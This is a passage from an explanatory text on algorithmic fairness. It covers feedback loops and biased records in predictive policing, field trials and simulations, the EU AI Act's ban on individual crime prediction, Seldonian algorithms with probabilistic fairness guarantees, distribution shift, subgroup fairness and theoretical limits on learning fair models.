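PredPol objected that its product did not use arrests or predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included incidents that led to no arrest. She explained that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison, and that any records that cover some areas better than others would raise the same problem. Critics also noted that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors.

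The simulation is good evidence that the algorithm reproduces the bias in police records. It is weaker evidence about the size of the disparity, because the local estimates came from a national survey. It also does not show how much additional crime the police would find. Oakland's police later decided against predictive policing, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

### The feedback loop as an urn

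Ensign and colleagues explained the feedback loop with an urn of colored balls. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime and share one officer. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn, but nobody records crime in the other area.

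Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each color and the officer finds a crime on every patrol. The first five days might go as follows.

| Day | Chance of patrolling A | Area patrolled | Total records in A | Total records in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | A | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | B | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 67% | A | 5 | 2 |

By the end of the fifth day, area A has 71% of the records, although the areas have equal crime. The officer has a one in two chance of patrolling the same area on all of the first three days, compared with one in four if a coin toss decided each patrol.

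A's share of the patrols eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, so there is an even chance that one area will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If the officer finds a crime on only some visits, the share takes longer to settle, but the range of results is the same.

A longer history makes the forecast steadier but not more accurate. Suppose A and B are alike, but past policing has left 20 records in A and 10 in B. The records will never show that the areas are alike. A's expected share of patrols stays at two-thirds forever, and B has only a 3% chance of ending up with more than half.

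When crime rates differ, even slightly, the result is more extreme. If 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B uncover a crime, the officer will eventually patrol only B. This could take a very long time, because if the urn keeps every record, the ratio of B's records to A's doubles only when B's records have grown about 2,000-fold. But in a simulation with larger differences, based on drug-use estimates for two Oakland areas, one area had taken all the patrols within 1,000 days. It had only 57% of the two areas' drug crime. (This simulation also deleted 1% of old records each day, because PredPol relies on recent data.)

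Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop. If these reports match the true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends about 60% of patrols to that area, close to the correct 57%. But when the researchers simulated PredPol itself, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many public reports.

### Correcting for patrols

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. The chance of discarding a crime equals the share of patrols that its area receives. Suppose an officer patrols area A 90 times and area B 10 times, and finds a crime on half of the patrols in each, producing 45 records in A and 5 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 4.5 in each, which correctly shows that the areas have equal crime. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's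 data this way, its forecasts stayed close to the correct share but still varied a good deal.

Adjusting crime records for where police patrol can work only if the police know how likely they were to patrol each area and separate their own discoveries from the public's reports, which need different weights. Every area must also have some chance of a patrol, because an area that officers never visit produces no discoveries to adjust. A force that always sends its officers to the 20 highest-ranked areas does not meet this condition.

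The correction also requires officers to find crime at a rate that matches how much there is. Suppose A and B have equal crime rates, but officers stop more people in A, so that half of their visits there uncover a crime, compared with a quarter in B. The corrected records will show twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues also assume that public reports match true crime rates, and they warn that the correction may fail otherwise.

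### How a system can be fair on the records and unfair in fact

Biased records can also make an unfair system pass every statistical test of fairness. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and a system perfectly predicts which members' offenses the police will record.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit an offense | 100 | 200 |
| Offenders whom police record | 100 | 100 |
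| People whom the system flags | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes according to the records | 0 | 0 |
| Offenders whom the system misses | 0 | 100 |

The system flags 10% of each group, makes no recorded mistakes and has perfectly calibrated scores. It meets all three families of criteria because the recorded base rates are equal and its predictions match the records perfectly. An auditor who used the same records would therefore find nothing wrong. Yet an offender in A is certain to be flagged, while an offender in B has only a 50% chance of being flagged. Group A also gets as much police attention as B, despite having half as many offenders.

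### What can be learned from biased labels

A fairness constraint can sometimes undo the bias in the labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies records that wrongly mark suitable members of a disadvantaged group as unsuitable. Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, half of each group is suitable, and the application forms show which half. A prejudiced manager has recorded 30 of the 50 suitable applicants in B, chosen at random, as unsuitable.

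If a program selects all the suited applicants, the records will show 30 mistakes. If it selects the suited applicants from A and nobody from B, they will show only 20. A program that minimizes recorded mistakes will therefore reject everyone in B.

Now suppose the program must meet equal opportunity, which means selecting the same share of the people recorded as suited in each group. If it rejected everyone in B, it would also have to reject everyone in A, making 120 recorded mistakes. Selecting everyone who is actually suited meets the constraint with only 30, so the program finds the right rule despite the manager's prejudice. It could not use that rule if it also had to have equal false positive rates. The rule selects none of the 100 people in A recorded as unsuited but 30 of the 80 in B, so it would look unfair.

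Blum and Stangl prove that requiring equal opportunity recovers the best rule no matter how many suited members of group B are mislabeled as unsuited, as long as some are labeled correctly. The proof assumes that B is no more than a third of the population, and that the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time and equally accurate for both groups. It also assumes that data is unlimited, true base rates are equal and mislabeling is random among B's suited members. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and classifier, but the best classifier must still be fair and robust, and the bias must stay within certain limits.

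Equal base rates may be realistic for drug use, but the errors in police records are unlikely to be random. Officers miss more offenses on streets they seldom visit, so the errors depend on location, one of the main inputs to a place-based system.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, asked what a developer can guarantee without knowing how the records went wrong. They imagine an adversary who knows the learning method and can rewrite a randomly chosen share α of the records. Let p be the smaller group's share of the population. For some sets of possible rules, whatever method the developer uses, there is a population and an adversary for which the gap in selection rates will, with probability at least one half, exceed that of a better available rule by at least

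α / [2p(1 − p)(1 − α)],

or by a full 100 points if the formula gives more than that. If the adversary can rewrite 1% of the records and the groups are equally large, the excess is about 2 percentage points. If the smaller group is 5% of the population, it is about 11 points. The number of records does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them would not help.

The proof uses two populations that differ only in rare cases. The rule that is fairer for one is less fair for the other, and the adversary rewrites the records so that both populations produce the same data. The developer cannot tell which population is real, so for one of them the developer must choose the wrong rule at least half the time. A related theorem shows that the chosen rule can be as accurate as possible and still be needlessly unfair, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

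Ordinary recording errors may do much less harm than errors chosen by an adversary. Konstantinov and Lampert describe learning methods that keep the damage close to the unavoidable minimum, so a small share of bad records need not ruin a system when both groups are large. But to guarantee more than the worst case allows, a developer needs evidence about how the errors arose, which the records alone do not provide.

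### The Los Angeles field trial

The studies of feedback described so far are simulations, but *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a real experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm like PredPol's or a police analyst, selected at random, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

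The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Total arrests in the three divisions were no higher on the algorithm's days. Inside the boxes, arrests were about twice as common on those days, but more crime also happened in the boxes the algorithm chose. In two divisions, the number of arrests per crime was about the same under both methods. In the third, there were 8.5 arrests per 100 crimes with the algorithm and 14.9 with the analysts.

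The study by Brantingham and colleagues is better evidence than a simulation that the algorithm did not greatly change the racial mix of arrests, but it does not show that the arrests were fair. The analysts may have relied on the same biased records as the algorithm, in which case both could be equally biased. Brantingham and colleagues say that they did not test for this. They also lacked data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Adjusting for crime rates matters when judging the police, but people who live in the chosen boxes may still object to twice as many arrests. PredPol's founders were behind the study, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

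### Victims' reports and their gaps

Brantingham and colleagues argue that most place-based systems avoid the Oakland problem because they use crimes that victims report. A resident whose car has been stolen will usually call the police even if no officer is patrolling nearby. If patrols don't affect the records, the feedback loop in the urn model does not arise. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, also describes feedback as a danger mainly for victimless crimes such as drug offenses, where officers have more discretion. Patrols can also deter crime without many arrests. In Pittsburgh, officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime in the targeted areas fell by 24% to 34%.

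*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) includes the Pittsburgh results in its review of earlier trials. The paper also shows why reports from victims can still mislead. It uses a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, in which between 13% and 33% of crime victims, depending on the district, said they had told the police.

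In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the past six months, and 13% of those victims reported it, which amounts to about 23 reports per 1,000 residents. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them reported it, or about 36 reports per 1,000 residents. Usaquén therefore had more victims per resident but fewer reports.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime based on these rates, trained a model similar to PredPol on the reported crimes, and had it select the 50 one-kilometer squares where it predicted the most crime each day. The model predicted 20% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be selected. A simple moving average made similar mistakes, so the errors came mainly from the data. Patrols in this simulation did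 not affect the records, so feedback did not contribute to the errors.

Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but the model still often chose the wrong squares. If four crimes happen in a square in Usaquén and each has a 13% chance of being reported, there is a 57% chance that police hear about none of them, and dividing zero reports by 0.13 still gives zero. A better correction would need a separate survey of every small area.

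It is hard to predict which groups such gaps would harm in an American city. One study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, but 25% to 33% of assaults between other pairs. Using reports might therefore send too many patrols to some Black neighborhoods and too few to others. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to look for areas whose records differ from those of similar areas, but warns that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime.

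### Comparison with older methods

Police forces that reject predictive software still have to decide where to patrol. The traditional alternative, hot spots policing, sends officers to places with many recent crimes, so it can have the same feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by simulating 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported crimes.

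PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of the eight cases. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of officers sent to Black and white neighborhoods. But its bias grew faster than that of hot spots policing, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases, the feedback sent more officers to white neighborhoods, the opposite of the result in Oakland. When the simulation included public reports, every crime had the same 40% chance of being reported, so the simulation did not test the problem found in Bogotá. The Baltimore results still suggest that a city cannot assume another city's findings about bias will apply to it, even if both use the same software.

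### Current use in the United States and Britain

Place-based prediction spread quickly in the United States. In a 2014 survey of police departments described by Motherboard, 38% said they already used predictive policing and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years. Several departments later gave it up. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, calls predictive policing one of the most debated and most often misunderstood police strategies.

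Some newer American systems select people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units. The units reportedly analyze Americans' financial activity and other data, then ask local police to pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. A search that finds something could add to police records in the same way as a patrol, while drivers whom police never stop would not appear in them.

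In August 2025, the British government announced that it would fund an AI-based crime map for England and Wales, intended to show by 2030 where crime is likely to happen. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Fighting crime with code* that Bedfordshire Police were using AI to try to prevent crimes such as domestic abuse, which is a different task from forecasting hot spots. The campaign group Liberty says in *Demand Limits on Police AI* that British police use algorithms to predict where crime will happen, who will commit it and who the victims might be. It wants independent tests before any system is used, and a ban on those found to be discriminatory. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* announced public meetings on the subject in three English cities for autumn 2026. The independent tests Liberty wants would help only if the testers had information from outside the police, because a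 test based on police records would pass the system in the table of offenders above.

### The EU ban on predicting individual crime

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car. A tool that marked a driver as a likely smuggler from bank records alone could be illegal in the EU, even if it was accurate and had equal error rates across groups.

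The word "solely" limits the ban. The ban does not apply to tools that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It also does not cover every reoffending score. A tool such as COMPAS that considers more than a profile may instead count as high-risk, which brings legal duties.

The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, because they do not assess a particular person. A police force in the EU could therefore use a system like PredPol to choose which streets to patrol, even if the force's records had the same gaps as those in Oakland or Bogotá. The ban could apply if the system also rated a named resident as a likely offender merely because of their address.

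## Seldonian algorithms and guarantees that hold with high probability

Most of the methods described so far try to make a system fair without estimating how likely they are to fail. Seldonian algorithms can also fail, but they limit how often. The user sets the largest acceptable gap between groups and how often the algorithm may exceed it. The algorithm then releases a model only if a separate set of records gives enough evidence that the model's gap is acceptable.

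Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call such methods Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. These algorithms do not provide certainty. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), states that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a learning system will never behave badly. The researchers' summary for general readers, UMass' *AI Safety*, explains that, in practice, an algorithm that had to be certain could never act.

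### How the method works

The user supplies a function g that measures unwanted behavior and is positive whenever the behavior is unacceptable. For a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap in selection rates, g is the gap minus 0.05. The user also chooses δ, the permitted chance of failure. If D is the data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm builds from it, the requirement is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

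The user doesn't need to know the gap for any particular model, because the algorithm estimates it:

1. The algorithm splits the records into two parts. In one version, the first part has 20% of the records and the second has 80%.
2. It uses the first part to choose one candidate, the most accurate model that also seems likely to pass the test in the next step.
3. It runs a safety test on the second part, measuring the candidate's gap and adding a margin of error that depends on δ and the number of people.
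4. If the total is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is 5 points and the margin of error will be 3. In the first part of the data, the most accurate model has a gap of 4 points, and a slightly less accurate one has a gap of 1. The first model seems to meet the limit, but it would probably fail the safety test, because 4 + 3 is more than 5. The algorithm therefore chooses the second.

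The split matters because a developer who tries many models on the same test data will eventually find one that passes by luck. Suppose 20 models all have true gaps slightly above the limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is then 64%. Testing a single candidate on unused data keeps the risk at 5%.

"No Solution Found" may mean that there is too little data or that the user has asked for something impossible. For example, a user might require a model's average prediction and average error to each be the same for men and women. If the true averages for men and women differ, no model can meet both requirements, a conflict much like the one over COMPAS.

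Thomas and colleagues suggest that a user who gets this answer keep the existing way of making decisions. That counts as a safe result under the guarantee, but if a prejudiced manager has been making the decisions, applicants will still face discrimination.

### The experiment on 43,303 students

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on the records of 43,303 university students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a four-point scale, from nine entrance exam scores. They defined unfairness as a difference between men and women in the average prediction error. Under this definition, predicting higher grades for one sex was acceptable if its members earned them.

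Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The difference in average error was 0.28 grade points for linear regression and 0.27 for both a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Thomas and colleagues ran three versions of a Seldonian algorithm with a limit of 0.05 on this difference and a permitted failure rate of 5%. The differences fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, and the algorithm always returned a model. Its predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

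The 95% confidence is approximate because these versions used Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample averages follow a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues call such versions quasi-Seldonian. They also trained each model 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. All the runs succeeded, but they shared nearly all their data, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would fail with new data.

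A simpler remedy is to penalize unfairness during training. A small penalty left a difference of 0.26, and one ten times as large reduced it to 0.04. A user would not know in advance how large the penalty had to be, whereas the Seldonian limit is in grade points, which are easy to understand.

An accurate model can produce such a gap even if the records contain no prejudice. Thomas and colleagues give an example with invented job applicants, whose average aptitude is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Each applicant's résumé score equals their aptitude plus random noise. Because the scores are partly noise, the best straight-line prediction of aptitude is two-thirds of the score. The average prediction is 0.67 for A, which is 0.33 too low, and −0.67 for B, which is 0.33 too high. The gap in average error is therefore 0.67.

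To reduce this gap to 0.1 without using group membership, the model would have to predict a value equal to 95% of the score instead of two-thirds of it. This would raise its mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91. Group A would benefit because its average prediction would be more accurate, but individual predictions would depend more on the noise in each résumé.

This example also shows how much data a strict guarantee can require. With a limit of 0.1, the version that does not assume a bell curve needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not. The t-test version needed around 10,000.

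### Tests of five fairness definitions

Thomas and colleagues also built a version for yes-or-no predictions and used it to predict whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0. Users can define unfairness with their own equation, for example by requiring that false negative rates for men and women differ by no more than 0.1. The algorithm calculates a range for each rate in the equation and checks the worst combination of values. The models did not use a student's sex to make predictions, but the algorithm needed it to measure the gaps.

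The researchers tried five definitions:

| Definition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Impact ratio | at least 0.80 |
| Difference in selection rates | 0.15 |
| Difference in false negative rates | 0.20 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 0.20 |
| Difference in both error rates | 0.35 |

They ran 250 trials with each amount of data. For every definition, the Seldonian models broke the limit less than 5% of the time, while ordinary methods usually broke it. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke at least one limit. The comparison is partly unfair because they weren't designed for all five definitions, but with little data they often failed even on the ones they were designed for.

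The limits in these tests were loose. A college could reject 30% of qualified women and 11% of qualified men and still meet the limit of 0.20 on the difference in false negative rates. The researchers chose these limits only for illustration, and tighter ones would have required more data.

### How many people the safety test needs

The strict version of the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. It works for any data whose values lie within a known range. If each group has n people in the safety test, the chance that the measured gap in selection rates is wrong by t or more is at most

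2e^(−nt²).

Suppose the limit is 5 points and the measured gap is 2. The test then has to rule out an error of 3 points, so t is 0.03. Setting the formula equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/t², which produces these figures:

| Permitted chance of failure | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4,100 |
| One in a thousand | 8,400 |
| One in a million | 16,100 |
| One in a billion | 23,800 |
| Zero | No number is enough |

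Each tenfold reduction in the permitted risk requires about 2,600 more people per group. Very high confidence therefore requires fewer people than one might expect, but no sample size reduces the risk to zero. A system that selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B could, by chance, select equal numbers from each group in a sample of any size, although this becomes extremely unlikely as the sample grows.

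These figures cover only the safety test. If the test uses 80% of the records, the developer needs about 5,100 people per group in total. Thomas and colleagues' strict version pairs each person in one group with a person in the other and averages the differences. For selection rates, this would require about 8,200 pairs. If roughly 40% of applicants are selected, a margin based on the bell curve would need only about 2,000 people per group, but its confidence level would be approximate.

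Small groups are much harder to protect. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error at 95% confidence is √(ln 40 / 200), or 13.6 points. A developer who measures a gap of 2 points can promise only that the true gap is below 15.6 points. Even if the measured rates were identical, the developer could not certify a limit of 5 points. Unlimited data on one group would reduce the margin only to 9.6 points. The algorithm would almost always have to return "No Solution Found", so the groups with the fewest records are the least likely to get a guarantee.

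A looser limit can be certified with far less data. With a limit of 15 points and a measured gap of 2, about 220 people per group are enough. A buyer who sees only "95% confidence" cannot tell whether the vendor has certified a limit of 5 points or 15.

Checking error rates takes more applicants than checking selection rates, because the false negative rate is calculated only from people who are suited to the job. In the hiring example from the start, 20% of group B was suited, so finding 4,100 suited people would take about 20,500 applicants from B. The employer would also have to find out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

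A limit in percentage points can also be misleading when an employer selects few people. If a system selects 5% of men and 1% of women, the gap is only 4 points, but the impact ratio is 0.2. An employer concerned about the four-fifths rule should certify the ratio instead. Suppose a test with 5,000 people per group finds selection rates of 40% and 36%. Hoeffding's inequality gives each rate a margin of about 2.1 points, so the ratio could be as low as 33.9/42.1, or 0.81, and the system passes. If both measured rates were 5%, the same method would need about 71,000 people per group to certify a ratio of 0.8, though a bound designed for rare selections would need fewer.

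### What a 5% chance of failure means

The failure rate describes the procedure before anyone sees the data. It does not mean that a passing model has a 95% chance of being within the limit.

Suppose 1,000 employers use the method on separate data, and every candidate model has a true gap slightly above the limit. On average, no more than 50 employers will receive a model, and the rest will get "No Solution Found". The guarantee holds, yet every released model breaks the limit. This is an extreme case, because the algorithm is designed to choose candidate models with gaps well below the limit. But the reliability of the released models also depends on how often the algorithm chooses a model that breaks the limit.

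Running the method repeatedly increases the risk of failure. Thomas and colleagues point out that if a developer runs it k times, the chance of at least one failure can be as high as kδ. A company that retrained its model every month for a year, with new data and an independent 5% risk each time, would have a 46% chance of releasing at least one model that broke the limit. It could keep the yearly risk at 5% by dividing that 5% equally among the 12 runs, but each month's test would then need about 6,900 people per group instead of 4,100.

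The guarantee also depends on the labels, so it offers no protection against biased records like those in policing.

### When the population changes

The calculations assume that the people in the safety test and the people the system later judges come from the same population. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, describe several ways in which this can fail:

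- In a demographic shift, the proportions of different groups change.
- In a covariate shift, the facts about people change, but the same facts still predict the outcome equally well.
- In a label shift, the base rate changes, but people with a given outcome still resemble those who had it before.

Most real changes combine several of these, and a guarantee may hold under one kind and fail under another. In a pure label shift, the suited applicants in each group look the same as before, and so do the unsuited ones, so a fixed model still selects the same share of each type. A certified limit on the difference in error rates therefore still holds, but each group's overall selection rate can change, as in the earlier example of a training scheme that raised group B's base rate.

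*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the Seldonian method to changes in a population's makeup. The user supplies the new proportions, or a range for each, and the safety test checks the worst case within that range. Suppose a system selects 40% of men of every age, 40% of younger women and 30% of older women. If older women are 20% of the women in the test data, the overall rate for women is 38%, and the gap between the sexes is 2 points. If the user expects older women's share to be between 10% and 40%, the largest possible gap is 4 points before adding a margin of error, so the system might pass if the limit is 5 points.

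But if older women later made up 60% of female applicants, the gap would be 6 points and the guarantee would no longer apply. The method also assumes that future applicants resemble earlier ones of the same sex and age, so it would not cover a change in older women's qualifications, for instance after a large local employer closed.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) allows for more general changes. The user limits how far each group's data may move, and Chen and colleagues calculate the largest gap that could result. For example, if up to 3% of each group's applicants could be replaced by completely different people, each group's selection rate could change by as much as 3 percentage points. If the rates moved in opposite directions, a certified gap of 5 points could grow to 11.

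A bound of this kind is only as reliable as the assumed size of the change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are impossible to model in advance, because they depend on complex social behavior or events that have not happened yet. In their example, based on US census data, a model trained to predict incomes in 2014 could be both less accurate and less fair by 2018. Applicants may also respond to the model, for example by rewriting their résumés to suit it.

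An employer could repeat the safety test after noticing a change, but if 500 members of the smaller group apply each month, collecting 4,100 new records takes more than eight months. The system may exceed the limit throughout that period.

The problem is worse when the harm appears slowly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a Seldonian algorithm for long-term effects. A bank might want to ensure that a new lending model does not reduce a disadvantaged group's savings two years after a decision. The bank only has records of what happened under its old model, so the algorithm reweights them to estimate what would happen under the new one. If the old model predicted repayment for a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time, each past case of that kind with that prediction counts three times.

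This works only if the old model sometimes made each prediction that the new one would make. It also assumes that the world has not changed since the bank collected its data. Weber and colleagues warn that this assumption may be unreasonable, because measuring a two-year effect requires records at least two years old.

### Subgroups that nobody listed

A system can meet its limits for race and for sex while treating some combinations of the two very differently. Suppose both racial groups have equal numbers of men and women, and the system has the following selection rates.

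| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Women | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both sexes | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A test that compared group A with group B and men with women would find no gap, even though men in group B have a third of the chance that men in group A have. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this fairness gerrymandering. Matsui Smola and Smola note that the 2018 work shows an audit of a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others.

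One solution is to list the combinations in advance and test them all. With 40 subgroups defined by race, sex and age, there are 780 pairs to compare. To keep the chance of any mistake at 5%, the developer divides that allowance by 780. If each measured gap is 2 percentage points and the limit is 5, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 11,500 people in each subgroup, less than three times the 4,100 needed for one comparison. The main obstacle is the size of the smallest subgroup rather than the number of comparisons. If that subgroup makes up 0.5% of applicants, the safety test needs about 2.3 million people.

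Kearns and colleagues define a large family of subgroups by a rule, such as every group that a weighted sum of protected traits can pick out, instead of listing each subgroup. They then train the model against an auditor program that searches for the worst fairness violation among those subgroups. Finding that violation can be computationally very hard in the worst case, although practical search methods often work.

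To account for small subgroups, their definition multiplies the gap between each subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population. If the limit on this product is 0.005, the selection rate of a subgroup with half the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 1 percentage point, while that of a subgroup with 1% of the population can differ by up to 50. This adjustment makes the guarantee achievable with a reasonable amount of data, but it gives small minorities much weaker protection.

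Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies a similar idea to calibration. It requires scores to be accurate, within a small tolerance, in every sufficiently large subgroup from a chosen family. An algorithm searches these subgroups for people who share a score that differs from their average outcome, then corrects their scores. For example, if 200 people in a subgroup have a score of 30% but 40% of them have the outcome, the algorithm raises their score to 40%.

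Each correction also makes the model more accurate. In this example, the correction reduces the average squared error for those 200 people by 0.1², or 0.01. If the algorithm corrects only differences of at least 10 points that affect at least 1% of the population, each correction reduces the overall error by at least 0.0001. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the algorithm must stop after at most 10,000 corrections. With limited data, the algorithm also has to avoid correcting differences that are only noise.

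Multicalibration therefore doesn't force a developer to make predictions worse for one group to match another. But it doesn't remove the differences in error rates that arise when groups have different base rates, and it covers only subgroups in the chosen family. If the records don't show who is disabled, for example, the algorithm cannot check its predictions for disabled applicants as a group. In American hiring, correcting scores by race or sex would also conflict with the 1991 ban on adjusting test results.

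### Criteria that nobody listed

A user could also name the wrong criterion or forget one. The checklist theorem by Matsui Smola and Smola seems to make this problem unavoidable. It concerns criteria that require both groups to have the same average of some quantity calculated from each person's data. The quantity might be years of experience, or 1 for people the system selects and 0 for everyone else. According to the theorem, if the groups' data differ in any way, some criterion of this kind is violated, however many others are satisfied.

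The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and is satisfied only if that distance is zero. If the groups' data differ, the arrow has a length above zero, so a criterion that measures along the arrow's own direction is violated.

For example, suppose applicants have 0, 5 or 10 years of experience. The shares are 30%, 40% and 30% in group A, and 20%, 60% and 20% in group B. Both groups average five years, so comparing averages shows no difference, but comparing the shares with exactly five years shows a difference of 20 percentage points. Two well-chosen criteria are enough to detect every possible difference when there are only three possible values, but no finite list of criteria is enough when there are infinitely many.

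The theorem is correct, but under it any difference between the groups' data counts as possible unfairness. The new criterion may have nothing to do with the system's decisions. If applicants from one group live farther from the office on average, the system will violate some criterion based on that difference, even if it ignores addresses. The lottery described earlier would also violate such a criterion whenever the groups' data differed.

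Matsui Smola and Smola recognize this limit. They state that a developer can certify a limited family of criteria, and that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the decision. They also found that this difference may be small. With the COMPAS data, the two most informative criteria left a difference too small to measure, but these criteria were mathematical combinations of the data rather than the familiar fairness measures.

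The theorem shows that a vendor cannot conclude from a list of passed tests that a product is fair in every respect. A developer can still certify that selection rates differ by no more than 5 points in a stable population. Certifying a long list of named criteria is also feasible. If a developer tested 100 gaps like the one in the selection-rate example and wanted to keep the chance of any mistake at 5%, the number of people needed per group would rise from 4,100 to about 9,200. Some criteria on the list might still conflict with one another.

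### Limits on learning from finite data

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) presents three theorems about why learning systems make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Two of them concern errors that no amount of data can remove. Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 20% for a group that makes up 30% of the population and 5% for everyone else. The lowest possible overall error rate is then 9.5%. Equal error rates would require raising everyone else's to 20%, which would more than double the overall rate.

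The same calculation applies if a better prediction is possible but the chosen type of model is too simple to make it. In that case, a different model or more informative records could help. Both theorems show that equality can reduce accuracy, but neither makes equality impossible to certify. A user could accept the less accurate system or allow a larger gap.

Than's remaining theorem seems more damaging to Seldonian algorithms, because it applies even when perfect prediction is possible. Than concludes that no method can guarantee fairness from finite data without assumptions about the population. The proof constructs an especially difficult population:

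1. Everyone in one group has the same outcome, so the group is easy to predict.
2. The proof divides everyone else into at least twice as many types as there are records, all equally common.
3. A coin toss decides the outcome for each type, and everyone of that type has that outcome.

The records can reveal the outcomes of at most half the types. For the others, any model is wrong half the time on average, so the expected error rate outside the easy group is at least 25%. Unfairness here is that error rate divided by the easy group's error rate, with a minimum denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. The theorem is that this ratio is at least one quarter on average.

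That result is weaker than it sounds because it does not rule out equal error rates, which give a ratio of 1, above the bound of one quarter. For example, a system that guessed at random for everyone would have an error rate of 50% in both groups, and so a ratio of 1.

The population is also unrealistic, because employers can't use the performance of one type of applicant to predict that of any other. Real employers can usually expect an applicant with four years of experience to perform somewhat like one with five. The theorem shows that no method succeeds in every imaginable population, but methods may still succeed in a typical one.

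Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, but this argument does not show that the difficulty comes from fairness. Even without a fairness requirement, the proof gives an overall error rate of at least (1 − p)/4, where p is the easy group's share of the population. If the easy group is 20% of the population, the error rate is at least 20%, however many records the developer has, because the proof can always construct a population with more types. The argument about exponential data relies on a weaker version of this bound.

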